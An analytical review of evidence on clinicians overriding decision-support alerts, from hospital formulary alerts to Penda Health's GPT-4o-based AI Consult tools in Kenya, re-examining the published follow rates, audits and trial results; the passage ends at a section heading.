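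Concordance studies also provide little evidence of whether Watson changed doctors' decisions, because in most of them the doctors had chosen the treatment before anyone consulted it. The Changsha team reviewed its 51 disagreements with Watson a second time and kept to its original choices, but the review was blinded, so it tested the team's consistency more than Watson's influence. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of specialists used Watson's advice while deciding how to treat high-risk breast cancers, and the advice changed 5% of their decisions.

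### Alerts that enforce the formulary

Some formulary alerts suggest a substitute as well as warning the doctor. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, usually by giving a reason. Such software is still in everyday use. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 trials of decision support for kidney patients. Most of the tools interrupted the prescriber as formulary alerts do, and clinicians followed 17% to 74% of the advice.

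Slight, Nanji and colleagues, in *Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics*, examined three years of alerts from clinics affiliated with two Boston hospitals. Doctors overrode 13,554 of 15,945 formulary alerts (85.0%), the highest rate of the six alert types studied. The formulary override rate for hospital inpatients was lower, at about 61%, in a study summarised by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

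Judging whether an override was appropriate takes more work than counting overrides. For *Development of an algorithm to assess appropriateness of overriding alerts*, Her, Seger and colleagues (2016) collected 5,000 overrides of formulary alerts at one of the Boston hospitals and found more than 1,150 different reasons in the doctors' comments. They sorted the reasons into nine categories and used the categories to write eight questions that a reviewer could apply to any drug.

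In a companion study, Her, Amato and colleagues (2016) had two pharmacists apply such criteria to the charts for 206 overrides involving the most used and most expensive non-formulary drugs. The pharmacists judged 17.2% of the overrides inappropriate, most often because the doctor had not first tried a formulary alternative. Overrides with no reason entered were more likely to be inappropriate. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, similarly found that 82.5% of formulary overrides were appropriate. The two studies share many researchers, so the second is not fully independent confirmation.

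A doctor who inappropriately overrides a formulary alert breaks the hospital's rule and may waste its money, but the patient may do just as well on the chosen drug as on the listed alternative. Overriding an alert about kidney function is more worrying, because a drug can build up to toxic levels in a patient whose kidneys clear it slowly.

Data from the Boston primary care clinics allow a direct comparison between types of alert. Poly and colleagues list the override rate for each type, along with reviewers' judgments of a sample of the overrides.

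| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Formulary | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |

Doctors overrode all four types of alert at nearly the same rate, but the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 12% to 92%. At these rates, doctors would override 85 of every 100 formulary alerts, 48 of them appropriately, and 78 of every 100 kidney alerts, only nine of them appropriately. A reader who saw only the override rates might conclude that doctors handled the two types equally well.

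The Watson studies and these records show that clinicians rejected machine advice both to follow local practice and to go against it. Chinese and Korean doctors chose local treatments over American ones, while Boston doctors chose drugs that were not on their local formulary. Many of these decisions were sound in both cases, so rejecting machine advice is not in itself an error. This also applies to the Kenyan clinicians who declined a language model's advice.

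The usual explanation for why clinicians override important warnings is alert fatigue, in which they see so many unhelpful alerts that they stop reading them properly. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, cites the inpatient results of Nanji and colleagues as an example, but cautions that they come from one hospital with an older, home-built system. Only 2.2% of overrides of kidney alerts there were appropriate. The researchers suggest refining the formulary, allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, which doctors usually had good reason to override, so that important alerts stand out.

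This is a sensible proposal, but override records cannot show that the formulary alerts caused doctors to ignore the kidney alerts. Doctors may have been short of time or disagreed with the kidney rules. A hospital could test this by switching off the formulary alerts for some doctors and checking whether they then heeded more of the kidney alerts.

The number of overrides depends on how researchers define an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 medication alerts, of types that doctors often override, and found only 7.3% clinically relevant. The same researchers had previously counted an alert as accepted whenever the doctor did not complete the order. They then found that many doctors had cancelled the order and prescribed the same drug again, so they began counting an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

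## Record review of an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics

Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits to Penda's clinics between July and September 2024. To find out what the clinician took from the language model's answer, the physicians compared the notes from before the answer with the notes the clinician finally saved. They had to compare notes because a model's answer, unlike a formulary alert, leaves no record of whether the clinician overrode it. The answer can run to several paragraphs, and the clinician may use a single sentence.

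The paper concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%), and that advice poorly suited to Kenya had reduced users' trust in the tool. Both conclusions are weaker than they look, but the counts behind them are among the most useful in this field.

### How the reviewers worked

The tool, AI Consult 1, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had no training on Kenyan patients and no access to Kenyan guidelines. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. The clinicians had been warned at an orientation that the tool could be wrong.

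Clinicians used AI Consult 1 in 36,670 of the 78,366 consultations in those three months. The researchers sampled only visits in which the clinician had asked for the "comprehensive consult", a long answer covering the diagnosis, tests, treatment and gaps in the patient's history. Clinicians chose it for only a small share of requests, and one told Obong'o and colleagues that it worked best for learning and for complex cases, so the reviewed visits may have been harder than average. A longer answer can also include more harmful advice, as well as more useful advice that a busy clinician never reads. The results may not apply to the short summaries that most clinicians preferred.

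Penda advertised for reviewers, received 162 applications and chose 30 licensed Kenyan physicians. After a half-day workshop, each scored the same 30 practice records, and the researchers compared the scores with a standard that four of the paper's authors had agreed on. All the reviewers passed. Two of those four worked for Penda, so the panel was not fully independent of the company whose tool it was judging.

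For each visit, a reviewer rated the initial notes, the AI's answer and the final notes, using Kenyan guidelines and their own judgement. A second reviewer, who could not see the first one's scores, rated a random tenth of the visits. Some clinicians consulted the AI more than once in a visit, so the 1,469 visits produced 1,880 answers. The reviewers considered only the first answer in each visit, so they could have missed cases where a clinician ignored that answer and acted on the second.

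### Errors in the notes and in the advice

Reviewers found a safety concern in 547 (37%) of the clinicians' own initial notes, and in 137 of these the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. They raised concerns about 63% of the notes they considered totally inadequate, compared with 14% of those they considered high quality.

Reviewers judged that 97% of the AI's answers dealt with all or most of the problems in the notes. Fifty answers (3.4%) contained something invented or clinically inaccurate. In one, the model misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. The model also flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

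The AI gave harmful advice in 115 answers (7.8%). The reviewers considered the safety concern major in 37 of these and minor in 78. The AI made broadly the same kinds of errors as the clinicians.

| Problem | Initial notes with a safety concern (547) | Harmful AI answers (115) |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate medicine | 272 (50%) | 54 (47%) |
| Important possible diagnosis left out | 230 (42%) | 37 (32%) |
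| Wrong diagnosis | 120 (22%) | 17 (15%) |
| Wrong or unsafe dose | 61 (11%) | 6 (5%) |
| Inappropriate test | 46 (8%) | 3 (3%) |
| Unsuited to the culture or context | 5 (1%) | 3 (3%) |
| Other | 66 (12%) | 24 (21%) |

Some notes and answers had more than one problem, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

Penda's quality team checked what had happened to the 115 patients whose clinicians received harmful advice and found no injuries. That is too few patients to rule out a rare serious injury, and the team was checking its own company's tool.

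One reviewer supplied ten of the 37 cases rated as major safety concerns. No reviewer rated more than four batches of 30 visits, so this reviewer rated at least 8% of their cases as major, compared with about 2% for everyone else. They may have been stricter than their colleagues or received a worse set of cases. Without those ten, the share of answers with a major safety concern would fall from 2.5% to about 2%.

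### Why Penda's own audit found no harm

Penda had already checked AI Consult 1 and found nothing unsafe. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal audit of 100 randomly selected cases from the tool's early months. Penda's quality team scored each answer from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess the remaining case because the notes had too little detail. OpenAI, which supplied the model and whose staff co-wrote the paper, also reported that none of the answers was harmful.

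Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. If 7.8% of answers were harmful and both groups judged them the same way, Penda would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none in 99. The audit may have included short answers, which have fewer opportunities for error, and the two groups almost certainly used different standards.

Penda reserved its lowest score for active harm, such as encouraging an unnecessary test or suggesting an inappropriate diagnosis. The later panel also counted omissions, and two-thirds of the answers it judged harmful raised only minor concerns. Answers with major concerns made up 2.5% of the panel's sample. If Penda's team would have objected only to those, it had about an 8% chance of finding none in its audit of 99 answers. Finding no harmful answers in a sample of that size is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%,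 so the audit was too small to show that the tool was safe.

The quality team also had an interest in the outcome because it was developing the tool. The outside panel's figure is the better estimate of how often a physician would object to something in a long answer, but it probably overstates how often the AI proposed something dangerous that the clinician had not already planned.

The audit and the review both found that clinicians did not always act on correct and practical advice. Penda's team noted many such cases.

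### What clinicians did with the answers

Clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 917 visits (62%), made minor changes in 358, and made major changes in 194. The reviewers attributed a change to the AI only if it departed from the initial notes and matched something specific in the AI's answer.

Of the 552 visits with changes, 436 involved changes to the treatment plan and 98 involved changes to the tests. One major change involved a child who came in with a cough and abdominal pain. The AI flagged long-standing soiling and suggested constipation as a possible cause. The clinician then examined the child, added a diagnosis, prescribed laxatives and gave advice on diet and a toilet routine.

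Clinicians removed a risk present in their initial notes in 67 of these visits and partly reduced one in 51, although the paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated. The AI gave harmful advice in 115 visits. Clinicians fully adopted it in 25, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48, so harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 visits.

By these counts, the tool made the notes safer in more visits than it made them worse. But the counts do not measure severity, and one dangerous prescription could outweigh several small improvements.

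The study had no comparison group of visits without AI, so it cannot show how many changes clinicians would have made anyway. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician may have made a decision before consulting the AI and recorded it afterwards. If the AI suggested the same thing, the reviewers would have credited or blamed the AI for the decision. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult 2 that did have a control group.

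### Where the 22% comes from

The 58% is easy to reproduce because 67 of 115 harmful answers reached the final notes, at least in part. The 22% is harder to reproduce. The paper describes it as the share of instances in which the AI gave beneficial advice, and the numerator is clearly the 118 visits in which clinicians reduced a risk, but at least three denominators are possible.

| What the denominator counts | Visits | 118 as a share |
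|---|---|---|
| Initial notes with a safety concern | 547 | 21.6% |
| Clinician reduced the risk (118) or kept to the risky plan (420) | 538 | 21.9% |
| Clinician reduced the risk (118) or kept to the risky plan despite helpful advice (362) | 480 | 24.6% |

Only the last of these matches the paper's description. In the other 58 visits where the clinician kept to a risky plan, the AI had not explicitly given helpful guidance, so the clinician had none to ignore. The published 22% must have been calculated from 547 or 538. The correct figure under the paper's definition is about 25%.

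This correction barely narrows the gap. A more serious problem is that "beneficial" covers only advice that could have reduced a risk in the notes. Reviewers rated 1,256 of the 1,469 answers as helpful, and many of those went to clinicians whose notes were already safe. Clinicians made changes in 552 visits. If helpful answers prompted all of those changes, clinicians acted on up to 44% of the helpful answers.

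Partial adoption also accounts for much of the gap between 58% and 22%. Clinicians fully adopted 22% of the harmful advice (25 of 115) and used helpful advice to remove a risk completely in 14% of the visits where they received it (67 of 480). The gap between these two rates is much smaller.

The gap also varies with the patient's age. The table below shows helpful advice as a share of the 547 risky notes, because the paper does not break down the 480 by age.

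| Patient's age | Harmful advice that reached the final notes | Risky notes that clinicians made safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 27 of 138 (20%) |
| 5–17 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 19 of 95 (20%) |
| 18–39 | 25 of 56 (45%) | 59 of 240 (25%) |
| 40–59 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 12 of 68 (18%) |
| 60 and over | no harmful advice | 1 of 6 (17%) |

The gap is 20 percentage points for patients aged 18 to 39, who made up half the sample. It is 69 points for those aged 40 to 59, but that figure is based on only 15 harmful answers. The paper does not explain the variation, and some of it is surely due to chance.

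### When doing nothing counts as following

After the review, the researchers looked again at the 37 major cases and found that many were judgement calls. In most of them, the AI had failed to correct an error rather than recommended something dangerous. For example, it had endorsed an incorrect test or treatment already in the clinician's notes.

Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and keeps it in the notes whatever the AI answers. If the AI approves, the reviewer can record that the clinician followed harmful advice. If the AI objects, the reviewer records that the clinician ignored beneficial advice. The clinician's behaviour is the same in both cases, but it raises the follow rate for harmful advice in the first and lowers the follow rate for beneficial advice in the second.

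The two rates therefore measure different things, because a clinician must change the notes to be counted as following beneficial advice but can be counted as following harmful advice without changing them. Clinicians left the notes unchanged in most visits.

A simple calculation illustrates how large this effect could be. It is not an estimate, because the paper does not report how many of the 115 harmful answers merely endorsed the clinician's plan. The calculation assumes that clinicians adopt the same 22% of the AI's proposed changes whether the changes are good or harmful, and that they keep between 78% and 100% of the plans it endorses. The lower figure is the rate at which they kept risky plans in the 538 visits above (420 of 538), usually against the AI's advice. They are unlikely to keep a plan less often when the AI approves of it.

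If *e* is the share of harmful answers that only endorse a plan, and *k* is the share of endorsed plans that clinicians keep, the follow rate for harmful advice is *ke* + 0.22(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 0.58 gives *e* = 0.36 / (*k* − 0.22). The result is 46% if clinicians keep every endorsed plan and 64% if they keep 78% of them. In numbers of answers:

| | Clinicians keep every endorsed plan | Clinicians keep 78% of endorsed plans |
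|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that endorse the clinician's plan | 53 | 74 |
| Endorsed plans that clinicians keep | 53 | 58 |
| Harmful answers that propose a change | 62 | 41 |
| Proposed changes that clinicians adopt (22%) | 14 | 9 |
| Harmful advice in the final notes | 67 | 67 |

If roughly half to two-thirds of the harmful answers were endorsements, the entire gap would appear even if clinicians treated good and bad proposals alike. The second review of the major cases makes that share plausible, but it covered only 37 of the 115 answers, and "most" of those 37 were omissions of various kinds.

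Other figures in the paper suggest that the share may be lower. Agweyu and colleagues describe five groups of visits:

- 803 in which reviewers found no risk in the initial notes and no new one afterwards
- 118 in which the clinician reduced a risk
- 420 in which the clinician kept to a risky plan
- 115 in which the AI gave harmful advice
- 13 in which the clinician introduced a new risk without the AI's prompting

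These add up to exactly 1,469, so the groups apparently do not overlap. The 118 and the 420 together account for 538 of the 547 visits that began with risky notes, so at most nine of the 115 visits with harmful advice began that way. If the AI had often endorsed a bad plan in those 115 visits, reviewers should have found many more of the initial notes unsafe.

The reviewers may have been inconsistent. A physician could have accepted a debatable prescription when reading the clinician's notes but objected when the AI approved it, because they expected better of the AI. This is plausible because many of the major cases involved judgement calls. Alternatively, endorsements may have been less common than the second look implies, in which case clinicians did adopt harmful proposals unusually often.

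The researchers have put the reviewers' ratings and the analysis code online, which may be enough to answer this question. Anyone could count how many of the 67 visits with harmful advice in the final notes had no changes due to the AI. A high count would mean that the gap came largely from endorsements.

Even if a gap remained after this check, it would not show that clinicians prefer bad advice, because some advice is easier to follow. Adding a medicine takes a few seconds, while a fuller history or another examination takes time that a clinician with a queue of patients may not have. Nearly half of the harmful answers concerned an inappropriate medicine. If the helpful answers more often required extra work, clinicians would have followed them less often for that reason alone. The paper does not compare how much work the helpful and harmful answers required.

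The 58% and 22% show that the clinicians were a weak safeguard, since harmful content remained in the final notes in more than half of the visits where the AI had offered or approved it. The figures are not yet enough to conclude that clinicians prefer harmful advice.

### How much of the bad advice was a local conflict

Agweyu and colleagues write that when the AI's recommendations were inappropriate, it was often because they did not suit Kenyan primary care. Their examples are tests that the clinics could not perform and medicines missing from local formularies. The reviewers' ratings do not support the claim that this was often the reason.

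Only 14 answers did not mostly or fully agree with local guidelines, and seven did not suit the patient's circumstances or the available resources. Even if these were 21 different answers and all of them were harmful, they would make up only 18% of the 115 harmful answers. When the reviewers classified the harm directly, they described three of the 115 as unsuited to the culture or context. Penda's earlier audit found no actively harmful answers, and its definition of such answers included those with a treatment plan that was not locally appropriate.

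The ratings could still have missed many local conflicts. For 1,153 answers, reviewers recorded that the visit had no constraints requiring the AI to adapt its advice. But clinicians do not normally write in a patient's notes that the pharmacy is out of a drug, so a reviewer reading the notes later would not know. The researchers gave reviewers Kenyan guidelines and protocols, but do not mention a list of what each clinic stocked. Some of the 54 harmful answers about medicines may also have involved drugs that Penda could not supply, although reviewers would more likely have objected to a drug that was wrong for the patient.

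Reviewers judged that the model's diagnostic reasoning only partly fitted the patient's clinical and social context in 78 answers and did not fit it at all in seven. This criterion included knowledge of local diseases. These 85 answers are 5.8% of the total, several times the number that conflicted with a guideline. A clinician may find this kind of misfit harder to notice than a recommendation for an unavailable drug.

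Local conflicts would probably be more common elsewhere, because Penda's clinics have laboratories, access to imaging and fairly complete supplies. A rural public dispensary might be unable to act on much of the advice that the reviewers considered suitable at Penda.

Advice to use an unavailable drug or test also tends to be useless rather than harmful, because the clinician cannot order it. That may be why clinicians mentioned such advice in interviews but it hardly appears among the harmful answers.

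### Did lost confidence make clinicians ignore good advice?

Agweyu and colleagues argue that the small number of badly fitting answers made clinicians lose confidence in the tool and then ignore many beneficial recommendations. They say that the interviews at Penda confirmed this.

The interviews offer only limited support. Confidence grew overall despite the complaints about how well the advice fit local conditions, and Obong'o and colleagues did not examine whether anyone who lost confidence then ignored good advice.

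The record review also could not show whether lost confidence was the cause, because it did not measure clinicians' trust and treated each visit separately. The researchers would have needed to know which clinicians had received badly fitting advice and whether they followed less of the good advice afterwards.

Use of the tool also kept rising, which does not fit well with a general loss of confidence. In July 2024 no clinic used it in more than 54% of consultations. By September, seven of the 16 were above 60%, and one had reached 81%. Clinicians may open a tool more often while following less of its advice, perhaps because managers encourage them to use it, but that explanation would need evidence.

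The follow rates also do not fit the explanation that clinicians had come to distrust the tool. Distrust should have made them less willing to follow any of its advice, including harmful advice. It might explain a low follow rate for beneficial advice, but not why they followed harmful advice at a much higher rate.

Clinicians may also have ignored good advice for more ordinary reasons. The comprehensive answers were long, and Penda had introduced the short summary because clinicians complained about this. Timing may have mattered too. While designing AI Consult 2, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians were uncomfortable reversing a plan they had already explained to the patient. A clinician who consulted AI Consult 1 late in a visit would have faced the same difficulty.

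Clinicians may also have been too confident in their own judgment, which is a different problem from distrusting the tool. Agweyu and colleagues raise this possibility, citing a Google experiment with simulated patients. Nurse practitioners and physician associates who worked with an AI system appeared to do better than more highly trained primary care physicians, who were more confident in their own plans but no more accurate. If overconfidence was the main problem at Penda, matching the advice to Kenyan guidelines would remove an annoyance but would not make clinicians much more likely to reconsider a risky plan.

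## Trials of a localised AI adviser in working clinics

AI Consult 2 checks a clinician's work whether or not the clinician asks. Penda adapted it to Kenyan guidelines and to the tests its clinics can perform. Two studies in 2025 compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and, according to the physicians who reviewed those notes, made fewer errors. Neither study found a clear difference in patient outcomes.

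### How AI Consult 2 works

The clinician fills in the patient's electronic record as usual. The tool checks five parts of the record: the main complaint and vital signs, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time the clinician finishes one of these parts and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o everything entered so far. The model has separate instructions for each part, which include details of Penda's clinics and Kenyan guidelines. It returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider.

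- **Green** means no concerns. A tick appears and the clinician carries on.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or ignore it.
- **Red** means a serious concern. A message covers the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

Clinicians can acknowledge a red alert without acting on it. If they change the record, the model checks it again and usually returns yellow or green once they have dealt with the problem.

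Korom and colleagues describe a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea whose clinician had prescribed metronidazole, although the stool test showed no parasites. A red alert recommended stopping the drug and continuing rehydration salts, and the clinician removed the metronidazole. Yellow alerts can matter too. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, a US public-radio report, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, Njeri listened to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

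Penda defined red alerts by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, for instance, trigger a red alert. An early version also showed red whenever the patient's history was incomplete. Penda's team thought those alerts were medically reasonable, but relaxed the threshold because acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' working habits too drastically. The colours therefore reflect what Penda thought its clinicians could realistically do as well as what is medically best.

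The team corrected other faults before and during the rollout. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of a half-written entry, which produced another red alert. In the first month of use, clinicians reported that the tool recommended tests their clinics did not have and prompted them for details that Penda does not routinely collect. Penda revised the instructions and thresholds to stop this. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool had flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not usually take. Nobody has published how many alerts had these faults before or after the changes.

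### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave AI Consult 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared the visits of 57 clinicians who had it with those of 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits, but their breakdown adds up to 39,579, with 20,589 in the AI group. OpenAI gives 20,859 for that group, so the breakdown probably has two digits transposed. This does not affect the error rates, which come from a sample of 5,666 visits.

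OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the 108 physicians who rated the sample. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results come from the period after 1 March, when Penda had begun coaching clinicians to use the tool.

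| | Reduction in errors, first month | Reduction in errors, main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the reviewing physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The share of visits with an inappropriate medicine fell from 59.4% to 52.3%.

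The raters often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they did not know who had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden a real difference than to have created a false one.

A greater concern is that the physicians judged the notes without seeing the patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 for those without it, and a fuller history can make the same prescription look better justified. The reductions in treatment errors were also larger when two OpenAI models rated the notes (21.5% and 19.1%) than when the physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because clinicians had grown used to writing notes to suit a language model.

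Only 29 of the 108 physicians were from Kenya. The researchers told all of them what resources the clinics had, but a physician trained elsewhere could still have marked down a treatment that is normal in Nairobi. A model trained mostly on Western text might favour the same treatments as that physician, and the tool would then have looked better than it was. The later trial used only Kenyan physicians and also found better-rated treatment plans, so this bias probably does not explain the whole improvement.

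### Coaching and the "left in red" rate

To measure how clinicians responded to the tool, Penda counted visits "left in red", where the model's last response on at least one part of the record was red. Penda could calculate the same figure for clinicians without the tool, because the software checked their visits too but hid the results.

At the start, 35–40% of visits were left in red in both groups. Clinicians were apparently seeing serious warnings and not acting on them. Penda reviewed its red alerts, judged them generally sound and set out to persuade clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and gave weekly feedback. Managers praised clinicians who used it well. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and their decile among peers, and many were surprised by their position.

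Some clinicians wrote up visits late, so a patient might have collected the medicines before the tool checked the prescription. As part of the coaching, Penda taught these clinicians to complete the record before sending the patient on.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Within the AI group, clinicians with the lowest rates left almost nothing in red by the end, but those with the highest rates got worse again in the final weeks. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes that set off alerts. The share of their visits in which the first response on any part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group did not fall.

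Korom and colleagues credit the coaching with much of the tool's effect, because treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month and by 12.7% afterwards. This is plausible but far from certain. Based on their published confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Penda also improved the tool during the first month. Responses had been slow when many clinicians used it at once, and red alerts did not always appear. Clinicians cannot act on a warning that arrives after the patient has left, so some of the later gain may have come from faster software. To separate the effects of coaching and software, Penda would have had to give all the clinicians the repaired tool and coach only half of them.

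### Deaths and near misses

Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group. Two of the patients died.

One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements. The other was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician did not have the tool. The software generated red alerts for this patient but hid them, as it did for everyone in that group.

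Korom and colleagues conclude that both deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. They may be right, but they made this judgement afterwards, about two patients. The infant's case is also weak evidence that clinicians distrusted the tool, because the alerts may never have appeared on the screen.

In three other reports from the AI group, the tool failed to suggest anything safer. One clinician misdiagnosed a child's stomach ulcer, another gave a woman in early pregnancy a drug she should not have had, and a third missed a positive test for a stomach infection. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new danger. This review was also internal and covered only 12 reports.

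### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues measured patients' outcomes in a larger trial at all 16 clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult 2 (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda.

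The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians reviewed the events without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinician did not (2.0%). These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, meaning the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), meaning the odds were lower with the tool.

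This can happen when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics whose patients differ. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinic A treats sicker patients than clinic B and the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
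|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool helps in each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of its patients attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. Adjustment corrects this by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for some clinical officers having more failures than others, regardless of the tools they use.

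The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it does not show that the tool prevented treatment failures, because the interval runs from a large benefit to a small harm. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. WEMU reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and explained that it was not statistically significant, but did not mention that more patients in the AI group had a failure.

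The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for software that only offers advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the paper, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Two other factors may have hidden a benefit. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same company, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already used AI Consult 2 and kept what they had learned. Patients' reactions are also a poor guide to good prescribing. In the earlier study, patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). When a clinician rightly withholds an antibiotic, the patient may return dissatisfied.

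### Better treatment plans, similar prescriptions

The physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the adjusted odds of a better rating were 71% higher for the treatment plan and 74% higher for the diagnosis. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre involved in the trial, bases its claim of better decisions on such ratings.

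The evidence that the tool improved clinicians' notes is stronger than the evidence that it improved their decisions. Clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record, which would improve a written plan even if the patient left with the same medicines. The researchers found little change in the particular prescriptions and diagnoses they examined. Clinicians with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for those without it, and both groups treated malaria, high blood pressure and child malnutrition in much the same way. Some of these patient groups were small, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to use the model.

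### Which red alerts clinicians followed

The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 918 safe and appropriate (494 definitely, 424 mostly). They rated 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as plainly so. The counts in the paper's flow diagram show how often clinicians followed the 42 alerts rated unsafe or inappropriate, but the text does not report this.

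| Physicians' rating of the alert | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) |

Clinicians at least partly followed 78% of safe alerts and 60% of unsafe ones. This is some evidence of calibrated trust, but with only 42 unsafe alerts, the true rate for those could be anywhere from about 45% to 73%. However, clinicians were about equally likely to follow safe and unsafe alerts in full, doing so in about a fifth of cases.

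This is the reverse of the earlier record review, in which clinicians followed 58% of harmful advice and 22% of beneficial advice. A red alert always flags a problem with the clinician's plan, so a clinician who changes nothing has rejected the alert, whereas in the record review doing nothing could count as following harmful advice. This difference may explain much of the reversal, and it makes the trial figures a clearer measure of how clinicians respond to proposed changes. The figures don't cover bad plans that the tool marked green, because the physicians reviewed only red alerts.

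The physicians judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about these alerts unjustified. Of these 716 decisions, 487 were to follow an alert partly. The physicians approved of 180 of the 195 decisions to follow an alert fully, 86 of the 573 to follow it partly and 18 of the 232 to ignore it.

Some of those clinicians may have had good reasons that did not appear in the notes, such as a patient who refused a test or could not pay for a drug. Agweyu and colleagues do not report which parts of the advice clinicians left out. The physicians also seem to have favoured following the alerts when they judged clinicians' responses. They rated 26 of the ignored alerts neutral or unsafe but approved of only 18 refusals in total, so they must have faulted at least eight refusals of advice they did not endorse. Perhaps they thought those clinicians should have fixed the problem another way.

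Even so, under-reliance was common. In the physicians' view, at most 18 of the 206 refusals of safe advice were justified. The other 188 or more were the kind of decision Penda's coaching was meant to prevent.

### Compliance helps only while the alerts are right

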